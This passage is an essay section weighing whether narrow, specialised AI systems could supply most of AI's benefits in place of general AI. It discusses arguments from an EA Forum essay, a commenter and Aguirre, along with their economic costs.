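The economic cost would be much smaller if narrow systems could provide most of what people hope to get from AI. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they could. Cars, aeroplanes and washing machines each do a limited job, yet together they have made a world that would seem magical to someone from the 17th century. The essay predicts that specialised AI will bring self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases. It also predicts that narrow systems will be able to invent new technologies by working with each other and with people, much as Drexler imagined for his services.

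The essay concedes that keeping to narrow systems may cost more and has its own dangers, and that an aligned superintelligence could do things narrow systems never could.

A commenter compares general AI to stem cells, which can turn into any tissue but are especially likely to cause cancer. An adult body has about 150 million specialised cells for each stem cell. But the body grows those specialised cells from stem cells, and many specialised AI models similarly begin as general ones, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants only narrow AI.

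Aguirre similarly argues for giving powerful tools to the physicists and biologists we already have, instead of building artificial colleagues for them. He accepts that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks it is better to wait, because people can still build more general systems later if they learn to do so safely, whereas they may be unable to undo a disaster. This is a strong argument about future generations, but it offers little to someone who will die of a disease before the slower research finds a cure.

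One piece of his evidence supports a different policy, which is to stop building more powerful general systems. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that language models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth, even if nobody trained larger ones. If Webb is right, a country could adopt that policy at little economic cost. But models of that size are already general, so his claim doesn't show that a country could manage with narrow ones.

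A narrow task such as driving can also require broad knowledge of the world. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which a developer uses half of its limited computing power for general training and the other half for training on a small range of tasks. The resulting system could be better than any person at its main job and nearly as good as a person at unexpected ones, but it would not be narrow.

Keeping to narrow systems would also mean giving up AI help with the many jobs too small to justify building a system for each. A factory could still use AI to predict when a bearing will fail, but a clerk who receives a recall notice in Portuguese would probably have to read it without AI.
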